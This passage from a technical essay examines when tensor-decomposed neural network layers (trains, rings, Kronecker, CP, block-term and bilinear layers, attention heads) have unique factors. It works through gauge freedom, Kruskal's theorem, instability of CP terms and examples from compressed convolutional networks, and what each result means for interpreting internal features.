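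Even the sizes of the internal indices can be ambiguous in a ring, because, as Gao and colleagues note, the same tensor may have more than one minimal set of sizes. A ring is also harder to take apart, because separating it into two pieces requires cutting two links, while a train requires cutting only one. The two links jointly carry what passes between the pieces, and it need not divide into a separate part for each link.

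### Kronecker products

The Kronecker product W = U ⊗ V consists of blocks UᵢⱼV. Tarasov and colleagues describe a rearrangement that flattens each block into one row of a new matrix. Every row is a multiple of the flattened V, so the new matrix has rank one. If W is not zero, the rank-one case of the two-matrix theorem implies that the only other factors of the same shapes are cU and V/c for a nonzero number c. A researcher can therefore read individual entries of U and V, including which ones are zero and how large each is relative to others in the same factor.

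The Kronecker factors are nearly unique only for a fixed choice of shapes. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be split into two 64 × 64 factors, or into a 32 × 32 and a 128 × 128 factor, and a matrix that is a single Kronecker product for one split usually isn't for the other. The near-uniqueness also disappears if the layer is a sum of R Kronecker products. Such a sum is a tensor train with two factors, and its internal index of size R brings back the GL(R) gauge freedom.

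| Layer | Stored numbers | Redundant numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker, 64 × 64 × 64, internal indices of size 8 | 2,048 | 192 |
| Train, 4,096 × 4,096, three factors, links of size 16 | 73,728 | 512 |
| Ring, 4,096 × 4,096, three factors, links of size 16 | 196,608 | 767 |
| Kronecker, 4,096 × 4,096, two 64 × 64 factors | 8,192 | 1 |

### A layer as a stack of sparse layers

Hamreras and colleagues rewrite a tensor-train layer as a stack of ordinary linear layers to support their claim that internal indices offer new latent spaces. Each linear layer applies one factor to the indices that factor shares with the data and leaves the other indices unchanged. Its matrix is the Kronecker product of the flattened factor with identity matrices, so most of its entries are zero. The intermediate results carry the internal indices, and these are the features researchers would follow through the tensor-train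 layer.

In the worked example, the stack applies H, then G, then F. With the original factors, H copies the four inputs, G computes x₀₀ + x₁₁ and x₀₁ + x₁₀, and F copies these two sums to the output. With X on both links, the two features after G are instead half the sum of all four inputs and half of x₀₀ − x₀₁ − x₁₀ + x₁₁. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), these features are (2, 0) in the original stack and (1, 1) in the new one. The second feature is therefore inactive only in the original stack, even though both stacks produce the same output.

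Besides gauge transformations, applying the factors in a different order also produces equivalent stacks, as Hamreras and colleagues point out. Take a layer W = Σₛ Aₛ ⊗ Bₛ and arrange its input as a table, so that Aₛ acts on the columns and Bₛ on the rows. We can apply either the Bₛ or the Aₛ first. The intermediate result has the index s in both cases, but it contains the input transformed by Bₛ in the first case and by Aₛ in the second. In general, no invertible matrix acting on s turns one intermediate result into the other, and the two may even differ in size. A rule that fixes the gauge would therefore not determine which features belong to s.

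### What survives of the internal spaces

The subspace belonging to an internal index does not depend on the gauge. In the example, the original features after G are the inner products of the input with (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the new ones are its inner products with ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Both pairs of vectors span the same plane. Only the part of the input in this plane affects the output, whichever gauge is used, but the choice of axes within the plane depends on the gauge.

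The spectrum across a cut at one link of the train is also invariant, because it depends only on the full weight. It consists of the singular values of the full weight flattened into a matrix, with the indices left of the cut as rows and those right of it as columns. At the first link of the example, the two singular values are equal (both √2), so the spectrum doesn't single out any direction in the plane either.

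However, the spectrum depends on how the neurons are numbered. The 4 × 4 identity matrix is the Kronecker product of two 2 × 2 identity matrices, so a train can store it with a link of size 1. If we swap the two middle rows, the link must have size 4. In a hidden layer, we can swap two neurons and the matching columns of the next layer without changing what the network computes. The spectrum across a cut therefore describes a layer with its neurons in a given order, and a researcher comparing the spectra of two networks would have to match their neurons first.

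### Experiments on internal indices

Direct evidence about internal features is scarce. In the current version of their paper, Hamreras and colleagues report from two experiments that these features are not inherently more class-selective (more specific to one class of input) than those of a dense layer. This is unsurprising if training does not favor any particular set of coordinates. A single coordinate's selectivity score would also change with the gauge, so it depends on the coordinates that training happened to reach as well as on the layer.

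Tarasov and colleagues survey tensor methods for language models and find that interpretability is one of the two least developed areas. None of the three substantive studies they describe interprets the internal indices of a compressed weight matrix. Compression research usually doesn't require interpreting them. For example, *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) stores the weights of a small GPT model as tensor trains and evaluates them by reconstruction error, loss and accuracy, which all depend only on the full weights.

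Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, doubt that factorizing a network layer by layer makes it more interpretable. They prefer to convert the whole network into a single tensor train, whose structure gives direct access to correlations and conditional probabilities. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach, but its classifier is a single tensor train from the start. The paper analyses the trained classifier through correlations and entanglement entropy, which measures how evenly the spectrum across a cut is spread, rather than through the values of individual internal features.

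Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also use gauge freedom to make parameters harder to interpret. They trained networks to classify voices by gender and found that they could infer the most common accent in the training data from the parameters. Converting the networks to tensor trains and retraining them greatly reduced this leak at a similar accuracy. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) likewise presents gauge transformations as a way to obscure a model's parameters. A random gauge transformation can scramble any pattern that exists only in the individual factors, which hinders interpretability researchers as well as attackers. It can't hide anything in the full weight, because anyone with access to the factors can multiply them together to recover it.

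## CP layers: when only scale and order stay free

The full weight of a CP layer, Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₛ AᵢₛBⱼₛCₖₛ, is a sum of R terms, each the outer product of matching columns of A, B and C. Because all three factors share the index s, inserting a matrix and its inverse between two of them generally changes the full weight. Under mild conditions the full weight determines every term, and the only freedom left is the order of the terms and how each term's scale is split among its three columns.

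This uniqueness made CP popular in psychometrics and chemistry long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) point out in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* that matrix methods need extra constraints, such as orthogonal components, to give a unique answer, and that these constraints often have no justification in the application.

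### Why a third factor removes the rotations

*Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) describes CP as a Tucker decomposition with a diagonal core, where Gₚₛₜ is 1 if p = s = t and 0 otherwise. In a Tucker layer, the core can absorb the inverses of any three invertible matrices. In a CP layer, the core has to stay diagonal, so we need to know which matrices X, Y and Z leave it unchanged when they act on its three indices.

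After X, Y and Z act on the core, its k-th slice (the matrix with the third index fixed at k) is X diag(zₖ)Yᵀ, where zₖ is row k of Z. This must equal the original slice, whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in position (k, k), so it must have rank one. Since X and Y are invertible, the rank of X diag(zₖ)Yᵀ is the number of nonzero entries in zₖ. Every row of Z therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, so Z can only rescale and reorder. The same argument applies to X and Y. The equation also requires all three matrices to use the same order and the three scales for each term to multiply to 1.

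In a two-matrix product, the corresponding core is the identity matrix, so the condition becomes XYᵀ = I. Every invertible X satisfies it with Y = X⁻ᵀ.

Rotating the factors can leave a matrix unchanged but change a third-order tensor. For example, let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and rotate them by 45 degrees to get u = (0.707, 0.707) and v = (0.707, −0.707), up to sign. The matrices e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ and u ⊗ u + v ⊗ v are both the identity. With a third copy of each vector, e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂ has two nonzero entries, both 1, while u ⊗ u ⊗ u + v ⊗ v ⊗ v has four, all 0.707.

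Each of the R terms in a CP layer has three scales whose product must equal one, so 2R scales are free, along with the order of the terms. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) defines uniqueness of a CP decomposition this way, allowing one permutation shared by all the factors and scalings that cancel. A 64 × 64 × 64 tensor with R = 8 is stored as 1,536 numbers, 16 of them redundant, while a Tucker layer with internal indices of size 8 has 192 redundant numbers. Within a term, signs can change only in pairs, so the sign of the whole term is fixed even though the sign of a single column means nothing by itself.

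### A proof from two slices

The argument about the core covers only those decompositions that we can reach by a matrix on the internal index. To rule out all others, we can compare two slices of T. If c₁ and c₂ are the first two rows of C, these slices are

T₁ = A diag(c₁)Bᵀ and T₂ = A diag(c₂)Bᵀ.

Both contain the same A and B, and only the weights of the terms differ. Suppose that A and B are invertible R by R matrices, that c₁ has no zero entries, and that the ratios ρₛ = c₂ₛ/c₁ₛ are all different. T₁ is then invertible, and B drops out of the quotient:

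T₂T₁⁻¹ = A diag(c₂)Bᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹diag(c₁)⁻¹A⁻¹ = A diag(ρ)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of T₂T₁⁻¹, and the ratios ρₛ are the eigenvalues. When all the eigenvalues differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale.

Because T₁ is invertible, any other R-term decomposition of T, with factors A′, B′ and C′, must have invertible A′ and B′ and no zeros in the first row of C′. By the same calculation, the columns of A′ are eigenvectors of T₂T₁⁻¹, so they match the columns of A up to scale and order. The columns of B are the eigenvectors of (T₁⁻¹T₂)ᵀ, and each pairs with the column of A that has the same eigenvalue. Finally, A⁻¹Tₖ(Bᵀ)⁻¹ = diag(cₖ) gives each row of C. This argument needs two slices, so it doesn't apply to a matrix, which has only one.

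We can try this on a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor from *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition* (Lebedev, Ganin and colleagues, 2014). Its first slice, T₁, is the identity, and its second, T₂, has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). So T₂T₁⁻¹ equals T₂, which has eigenvalues 1 and 2 with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Solving for the other factors gives two terms.

| | Column of A | Column of B | Column of C |
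|---|---|---|---|
| First term | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Second term | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

If a layer applies this tensor to two separate inputs x and z, its output is (1, 0) times (x₁ − x₂)(z₁ + z₂), plus (1, 1) times x₂(z₁ + 2z₂). No other pair of terms of this form gives the same output, so a researcher can report these two channels as facts about the layer.

Lebedev and colleagues used the tensor to show that one cannot find the terms one at a time. Subtracting the best single term and then fitting the best single term to the remainder left a relative error of 0.35, while fitting both terms together reduced it to about 10⁻⁷. For a matrix, by contrast, the one-at-a-time method always gives the best approximation.

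The proof also works under weaker assumptions. If c₁ contains a zero or two ratios are equal, weighted sums of slices can replace T₁ and T₂. Suitable sums exist whenever no two columns of C are multiples of each other. A and B can also have more rows than columns if their columns are linearly independent. Domanov and De Lathauwer state this version of the theorem and trace an earlier one, which also requires the columns of C to be linearly independent, to R. Jennrich.

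### Kruskal's theorem

Both versions require R to be no larger than two of the outer dimensions. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem without this restriction. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The ordinary rank is the largest k such that at least one set of k columns is linearly independent. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2 and k-rank 2. The matrix with columns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) also has rank 2, but its k-rank is 1.

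Kruskal's theorem says that if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then T has rank exactly R, and its decomposition into R terms is unique up to scale and order. In the 2 × 2 × 2 example all three k-ranks are 2, so both sides equal 6 and the condition just holds. Jacobsson gives the condition for tensors with d indices, in which the k-ranks of the d factor matrices must add up to at least 2R + d − 1.

For generic factors, the k-rank is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. With three outer dimensions of size n, the condition then holds for R from 2 to 1.5n − 1 (*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, 2020). For n = 64, the limit is 95 terms.

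Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness, but it is necessary only for very small R. Domanov and De Lathauwer cite a proof that it is necessary for R = 2 or 3, and for R = 4 if every k-rank equals the corresponding rank. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces k-ranks with ordinary ranks and certifies uniqueness in cases that Kruskal's condition misses. For generic factors, uniqueness holds far beyond Kruskal's bound. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* puts the limit at roughly n²/3 terms for an n × n × n tensor, or 1,378 terms for n = 64.

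The generic result guarantees nothing about a particular trained layer, but one can check Kruskal's condition on that layer's factors. The check takes a lot of computation when R exceeds the outer dimensions, because k-rank is defined over every subset of columns. When R is small enough, it is easier to confirm that two of the factor matrices have linearly independent columns and that the third has no two proportional columns.

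The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the decomposition. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz, 2026) notes that the known algorithmic versions don't run in polynomial time and that nobody knows whether one could. This is an obstacle to decomposing a dense layer. It matters less for reading a layer trained in CP form, because the factors are already stored and the theorem guarantees that they are unique up to scale and order.

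### Two terms that share a vector

Suppose that two terms have the same vector in the third factor. Their sum is

a₁ ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c + a₂ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ c = (a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ) ⊗ c.

The bracket contains an ordinary product of two matrices with an internal index of size 2, so the 45-degree rotation can again be applied within this pair. Domanov and De Lathauwer accordingly list a k-rank of at least 2 in every factor as a necessary condition for uniqueness.

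When two columns of C are proportional to the same vector c, the other terms remain unique if A and B have linearly independent columns and no other columns of C are proportional. In the two-slice proof, the shared vector makes two eigenvalues equal, so T₂T₁⁻¹ still determines the plane containing a₁ and a₂ but not the two vectors within it. The matrix a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ and the vector c are still determined up to a scale factor that can be moved between them. Domanov and De Lathauwer also give conditions under which one factor matrix is unique even though the others are not. Their conditions hold for C when there are three terms, A and B are invertible, and two columns of C are equal.

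Generic factors contain no shared vectors, but tying weights together can create them.

### Too many terms

Uniqueness can also fail because R is too large for the size of the tensor. Let T₁ be the 2 by 2 identity and T₂ a rotation by 90 degrees. The rotation has no real eigenvectors, so the tensor can't be decomposed into two real terms, and a layer with real weights needs three. Each k-rank is at most 2, so the three sum to at most 6, which is less than the 8 that Kruskal's condition requires for three terms.

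Uniqueness fails for a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with three terms. Each term's three vectors have six entries in total, but two degrees of freedom only move scale between the vectors, so specifying a term takes four numbers. Three terms take 12 numbers and the tensor has only eight entries, which leaves a four-dimensional family of decompositions. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, give the general form of this count, which rules out generic uniqueness once R exceeds n₁n₂n₃/(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2). The limit here is 2.

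Compressed layers usually stay well below the limit because engineers choose a small R to save memory. A more practical concern for these layers is whether tiny changes in the weights can disrupt a unique decomposition.

### Unique but unstable

Take the 2 × 2 × 2 example again, but change the second slice so that its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1 + ε). The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 + ε, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, ε), so the decomposition is unique for every nonzero ε. In the first slice, the two terms contribute the matrices with these rows:

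| | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | (1, −1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| ε = 0.01 | (1, −100), (0, 0) | (0, 100), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| ε = 0.02 | (1, −50), (0, 0) | (0, 50), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

When ε is small, the columns within each factor are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, and the two terms are huge but almost cancel. Changing one weight from 1.01 to 1.02 halves both terms. In theory, each term in such a layer has a unique size, but rounding the weights to two or three digits could completely change the size a researcher reads.

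Beltrán and colleagues measure this effect with a condition number, the largest ratio of the change in the terms to a very small change in the tensor that preserves its rank. They prove that its average over random tensors of rank two is infinite, and they extend the result to most higher ranks under a mild assumption. The average is infinite because very large values are too common, but a typical tensor's condition number can still be finite.

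The result depends on how one draws the random tensors. Tensors built from random factors are much better conditioned, and Beltrán and colleagues warn that researchers who test their algorithms only on such tensors get overly favourable results. A trained CP layer is not drawn at random in either way, so we can infer little about its condition number from either average. However, we can compute that number directly from the layer's factors with a closed formula.

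The directions of the terms are more stable than their sizes. When each term is scaled to length one, the average condition number for tensors of rank two is finite, and numerical experiments by Beltrán and colleagues suggest that this also holds for much higher ranks. In the table, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.02 halves the size of the terms but turns each of their vectors by less than one degree. According to *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (2016), even terms that are orthogonal to each other are ill-conditioned if their sizes differ by several orders of magnitude.

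### Terms that grow without bound

At ε = 0, the second slice has only one eigenvector direction and the two-term decomposition disappears. de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, describe what happens on the way there with a sequence of two-term tensors,

Tₙ = n(a + b/n)⊗³ − n a⊗³,

where v⊗³ means v ⊗ v ⊗ v. If we multiply out the first term, the part n a⊗³ cancels and leaves

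Tₙ = (a ⊗ a ⊗ b + a ⊗ b ⊗ a + b ⊗ a ⊗ a) + (1/n)(a ⊗ b ⊗ b + b ⊗ a ⊗ b + b ⊗ b ⊗ a) + (1/n²) b⊗³.

As n grows, Tₙ converges to the first bracket, while both terms grow in proportion to n. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the sizes (square roots of the sums of squared entries) are as follows.

| n | Size of first term | Size of second term | Distance from Tₙ to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.15 | 10 | 0.173 |
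| 100 | 100.02 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.00 | 1,000 | 0.0017 |

The limit has rank three, so no two-term tensor equals it, and it has no best two-term approximation because a larger n always gives a better one. If we train a two-term layer to match this limit, the error can approach zero only if the terms grow without bound. The layer's function converges while its terms keep growing, so the size of a term mainly reflects when training stopped.

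De Silva and Lim show that tensors without a best two-term approximation are not rare. For every size of three-index tensor with dimensions of at least 2, they fill a region of positive volume, so a random tensor can be one of them. A best approximation always exists when only one term is used or when the target is a matrix.

Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that tensors with fewer than R terms cannot come arbitrarily close to T if 2R ≤ k_A + k_B + k_C − 1, a condition slightly weaker than Kruskal's. The theorem does not apply to the limit in the example, because each of its factor matrices contains the vector a twice and so has a k-rank of 1. The theorem also does not rule out a problem for engineers compressing a layer, which is that a best approximation with fewer terms than the original may not exist.

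### What happened in compressed convolutions

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. Its weights form a tensor with four indices: two for the position within the filter, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. In early work on CP compression, Lebedev and colleagues replaced this tensor with a CP decomposition, which turns one convolution into four that take less computation. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, a decomposition with 200 terms made the second convolutional layer 3.6 times faster and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

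Lebedev and colleagues report that gradients in the new layers tended to explode during further training, and they recommend a low learning rate or keeping some of the layers fixed. When they tried to refine the decomposition by matching the original layer's outputs, large learning rates again led to exploding gradients, and small ones made hardly any progress. They suspected that the instability described by de Silva and Lim was the cause, but did not test this.

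In *Stable Low-rank Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Network*, Phan, Sobolev and colleagues (2020) examined the terms directly and found diverging ones in most of their decompositions. In a 500-term decomposition of one of the last layers of ResNet-18, another image classifier, the largest term was more than 30 times the size of the smallest.

A lack of uniqueness probably does not explain the large terms that cancel. Phan and colleagues combine the two position indices into one of size 9, and the late layer they report in most detail has 512 input and 512 output channels. For generic factors with R = 500, the k-ranks add up to 9 + 500 + 500 = 1,009, which exceeds the 1,002 that Kruskal's condition requires. The compressed layer therefore has only one decomposition up to scale and order, and that decomposition contains these terms.

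Phan and colleagues propose correcting the factors before training continues. They add a little random noise to all three factor matrices and define the sensitivity of the decomposition as the expected squared change in the full weight, divided by R times the variance of the noise. Sensitivity is the reverse of the condition number, which measures how much the terms change when the full weight does. Their method minimizes sensitivity over all factors that approximate the original layer at least as well as before.

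The correction is more than a gauge transformation. Part of the improvement can come from better scales, since multiplying a column of A by 10 and dividing the matching column of B by 10 changes the sensitivity. But rescaling cannot change the size of a whole term. Where the decomposition is unique, the terms can shrink only if the full weight changes, so the method replaces the compressed layer with a slightly different one whose approximation error is no worse.

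In the late ResNet-18 layer, an ordinary decomposition did not recover the original accuracy after further training, even with 500 terms. With the correction, 450 terms were enough, and 250 terms came within one percentage point of the original accuracy. Phan and colleagues then compressed all the convolutional layers by applying a Tucker decomposition and then a corrected CP decomposition to its core. The compressed network needed 3.09 times fewer operations and lost 0.69 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

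Later work keeps this diagnosis but changes the remedy. *How to Train Unstable Looped Tensor Network* (2022) extends the sensitivity correction to tensor rings, which have a similar instability. *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead changes the fitting error, using a matrix computed from training images. On GoogLeNet compressed by a factor of 1.63, an ordinary CP fit reached 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.58 over random starting points. The new version reached 63.25%, with a spread of 0.05. The accuracy has become reproducible, but two runs with equal accuracy could still consist of different terms.

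### Blocks that are unique when their parts are not

A block-term decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of low-rank tensors instead of single outer products. In its simplest form, each block is (AₕBₕᵀ) ⊗ cₕ, where Aₕ and Bₕ each have L columns. CP terms that share the vector cₕ form such a block, so the non-uniqueness they cause in CP is normal in a block-term decomposition.

The two-slice proof carries over with small changes. Placing the matrices Aₕ side by side gives A, and the matrices Bₕ give B in the same way. If A and B are invertible, T₂T₁⁻¹ again equals A diag(ρ)A⁻¹, but now each block has a single ratio ρₕ that appears L times. If different blocks have different ratios, the eigenspace for ρₕ is the L-dimensional column space of Aₕ. The tensor therefore determines this subspace, and with it the matrix AₕBₕᵀ up to scale. Any invertible L by L matrix can still mix the columns of Aₕ,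 as in every two-matrix product.

Attention without softmax has a similar structure. Each head h has two products, Mₕ = QₕKₕᵀ and Nₕ = VₕOₕ. Through head h, a position with vector x receives (xᵀMₕz)(zᵀNₕ) from each position it attends to, where z is that position's vector. Summing over heads gives the four-index tensor Σₕ Mₕ ⊗ Nₕ, in which each head is one block.

The heads would not be identifiable if Mₕ and Nₕ could be any matrices, because

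M₁ ⊗ N₁ + M₂ ⊗ N₂ = (M₁ + M₂) ⊗ N₁ + M₂ ⊗ (N₂ − N₁).

In a layer with 512-dimensional vectors and eight heads of size 64, each Mₕ has rank at most 64, while M₁ + M₂ generally has rank 128, which is too high for one head. Suppose the columns of all the query matrices together are linearly independent, the same is true of the key matrices, and no Nₕ is a linear combination of the others. The tensor then determines the set of all weighted sums of the Mₕ. A sum that involves m heads has rank 64m, so the only members of this set that a single head can represent are multiples of the individual Mₕ. The heads are therefore unique up to their order and a scale factor for each head, since multiplying Mₕ by a nonzero constant and dividing Nₕ by it leaves the tensor unchanged.

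In self-attention, the same vector z supplies both the key and the value, so the function does not determine the whole tensor. The same problem affects layers that multiply two projections of the same input. For generic weights and heads of size two or more, the heads are still identifiable. If x is perpendicular to the query columns of every head but one, only that head responds, and each output is a product of two linear functions of z. When several heads respond, some outputs do not have this form. The function therefore determines which inputs isolate a head, and the layer's outputs on those inputs determine that head's two products up to scale.

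A researcher can therefore say that one head of such a layer compares certain features of x and z and copies others, but a claim about the fifth coordinate of that head's query vector still depends on an arbitrary choice.

Sharing keys and values between heads removes even this limited identifiability. In grouped-query attention, the heads of a group have the same K and V, so M₁ + M₂ = (Q₁ + Q₂)Kᵀ has no higher rank than M₁ and fits into one head. Without softmax, we can mix the group's query matrices with any invertible matrix and compensate by mixing the output matrices with its inverse, so only the group as a whole is identifiable. Softmax prevents this mixing, because the theorem that Tran and colleagues cite for softmax heads requires only that the heads' products QKᵀ have full rank and differ from one another.

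## Bilinear and polynomial layers: what the function fixes

A CP layer with two separate inputs usually has only one set of terms, up to scale and order. A bilinear layer uses the same input twice, so its function determines only part of the weight tensor. Two bilinear layers with different hidden units can therefore compute the same function, even if each layer's tensor has a unique decomposition. Networks whose hidden units raise one linear combination of the inputs to a power avoid this problem, and uniqueness theorems exist for them even with many layers.

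### Hidden units as CP terms

In the bilinear layer D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), let lₕ and rₕ be row h of L and R, and let cₕ be column h of D. Hidden unit h multiplies lₕ·x by rₕ·x and adds cₕ times this product to the layer's output. The unit contributes the CP term cₕ ⊗ lₕ ⊗ rₕ to the full weight tensor T. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) builds this tensor by joining the two input matrices through the diagonal core of a CP decomposition.

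Bilinear layers are a simplified version of the gated layers in most current language models, which apply a nonlinear function to Rx before multiplying. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained without the nonlinearity reach the same loss in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss with the same amount of data. But Tarasov and colleagues point out that deployed models keep the nonlinear gate, so anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train one from scratch.

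### Only the symmetric part affects the output

Output i of the layer is xᵀTᵢx, where Tᵢ is the matrix with entries Tᵢⱼₖ for fixed i. Like any square matrix, Tᵢ is the sum of a symmetric part Sᵢ = ½(Tᵢ + Tᵢᵀ) and an antisymmetric part ½(Tᵢ − Tᵢᵀ). If A is antisymmetric, then xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx is zero for every x. Pearce and colleagues therefore discard the antisymmetric part and analyse only Sᵢ.

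The function determines all of Sᵢ. If the input is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, output i is the j-th diagonal entry of Sᵢ. If the input is 1 only in positions j and k, output i is the sum of the two diagonal entries and twice the entry in row j and column k. With 64 inputs, the function fixes 2,080 numbers per output, while Tᵢ has 4,096 entries. Two bilinear layers can compute the same function even if their full tensors differ, so comparing their symmetrized tensors is the way to check whether the functions agree.

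Biases do not change the argument. Pearce and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input and store each bias as an extra column of L or R, so a layer with d inputs and biases becomes one with d + 1 inputs and no biases.

Swapping lₕ and rₕ in one unit changes T but not the function. This swap is harmless, since the unit still multiplies the same two numbers. The next example shows that the units themselves can also change while the function stays the same.

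### One function, many pairs of units

Take two inputs and the two outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂². The obvious layer has the hidden units x₁² and x₂². Another layer has the units x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), because the product equals x₁² − x₂² and

x₁² + x₂² = 2x₁² − (x₁² − x₂²).

| | Two squares | A square and a product |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of L | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Rows of R | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, −1) |
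| Rows of D | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, −1), (0, 1) |
| Rows of T₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) |
| Rows of T₂ | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, −1), (1, −1) |
| Rows of S₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Rows of S₂ | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, 0), (0, −1) |

Both layers satisfy Kruskal's condition, since all their k-ranks are 2 and 2 + 2 + 2 = 2·2 + 2. Each tensor therefore has exactly one decomposition into two terms, up to scale and order. The two layers compute the same function without contradicting Kruskal's theorem because their tensors differ, but only in the antisymmetric part, which does not affect the output.

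Both layers contain the unit x₁², but deleting it affects them differently. For the input (2, 1), both layers return (5, 3). Without x₁², the layer with two squares returns (1, −1) and the other returns (−3, 3). So a unit's effect on the output may not be well defined, even when two equivalent layers share that unit.

We can find every two-unit layer with this function. The two outputs are linearly independent, so D must be invertible, and each unit must be a combination of the outputs, which has the form ax₁² + bx₂². If a and b have the same sign, this expression is zero only at the origin. A product of two linear expressions is zero along at least one line, so a and b can't have the same sign. Up to scale, the possible units are therefore x₂² and

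x₁² − t²x₂² = (x₁ + tx₂)(x₁ − tx₂), for any t ≥ 0.

Any two of them suffice. For example, t = 1 and t = 2 give the units u = x₁² − x₂² and v = x₁² − 4x₂², neither of which is one of the original squares. The outputs are then (5u − 2v)/3 and u.

More inputs or outputs would not help, because for any linear expressions a and b and any output vectors c₁ and c₂,

c₁a² + c₂b² = (c₁ + c₂)a² − c₂(a + b)(a − b).

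Any bilinear layer with two square units therefore has other representations with the same number of units.

### Squares only, and a single output

The ambiguity disappears if we allow only square units (L = R). In the list of possible units above, only x₁² (the case t = 0) and x₂² are squares, so the original pair is the only one left. More generally, the tensor of a layer with L = R is symmetric in its two input indices, so the function determines the whole tensor, and Kruskal's theorem applies to the function as well.

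The second output is essential. If the layer has only the output x₁² + x₂², even squares can be rotated:

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

A single quadratic output corresponds to one symmetric matrix, here the identity, so its factors can be rotated without changing the function, as in a product of two matrices. A second output adds a second matrix, and a rotation that preserves the first will generally change the second. A higher power also removes this freedom, since it gives the tensor a third index. Usevich and colleagues therefore require a power of at least 3 when there is only one output.

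### What uniqueness requires of products

After symmetrization, hidden unit h contributes cₕ ⊗ Mₕ, where Mₕ = ½(lₕrₕᵀ + rₕlₕᵀ). This matrix has rank one if lₕ and rₕ are parallel, as when the unit squares a linear function, and rank two otherwise. If the function determines Mₕ, it also determines lₕ and rₕ up to scale and order, because a quadratic polynomial that splits into two linear factors has only one such factorization, up to scale and order. The remaining question is whether the function determines the individual terms cₕ ⊗ Mₕ.

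Writing a tensor as a sum of such terms is a block-term decomposition with blocks of rank two. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) calls such a decomposition unique if any other one contains the same terms in a different order. The two-slice argument for blocks shows that the decomposition is unique if the vectors l₁, r₁, l₂, r₂, … are linearly independent and no two columns of D are proportional. The plane spanned by lₕ and rₕ is then an eigenspace that the function determines, and we can recover every term from these planes. For instance, the units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are the only pair that produces the outputs x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ − x₃x₄.

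Squares violate this condition because lₕ and rₕ are parallel, so each unit uses only one of the two dimensions available to it. The alternative layers in the example use the spare dimension.

The condition also treats L and R as one collection of vectors. Checking them separately would miss the non-uniqueness that can arise when a vector appears in both. Suppose one unit computes x₁x₂, with x₁ on the L side, and another computes x₃x₁, with x₁ on the R side. The rows of L are independent, as are the rows of R, so if the columns of D are also independent, the tensor satisfies Kruskal's condition. But the layer's output is x₁(c₁x₂ + c₂x₃), and the bracket is a product of two matrices with an internal index of size 2, so different units can give the same function. For example, the units x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) do so with output vectors ½(c₁ + c₂) and ½(c₁ − c₂).

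### Counting units

Linear independence limits this sufficient condition to layers with at most half as many hidden units as inputs. Most feedforward layers have more hidden units than inputs, and for those a count of parameters at least rules out some cases. Consider N units, d inputs and K outputs. Each unit has 2d + K weights, two of which only move scale between its three vectors, and the function contains Kd(d + 1)/2 numbers. For finite identifiability, where generic weights have at most finitely many inequivalent alternatives, we need

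N(2d + K − 2) ≤ Kd(d + 1)/2.

In the example with two squares, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6. The difference of 2 matches the two values of t we could choose freely.

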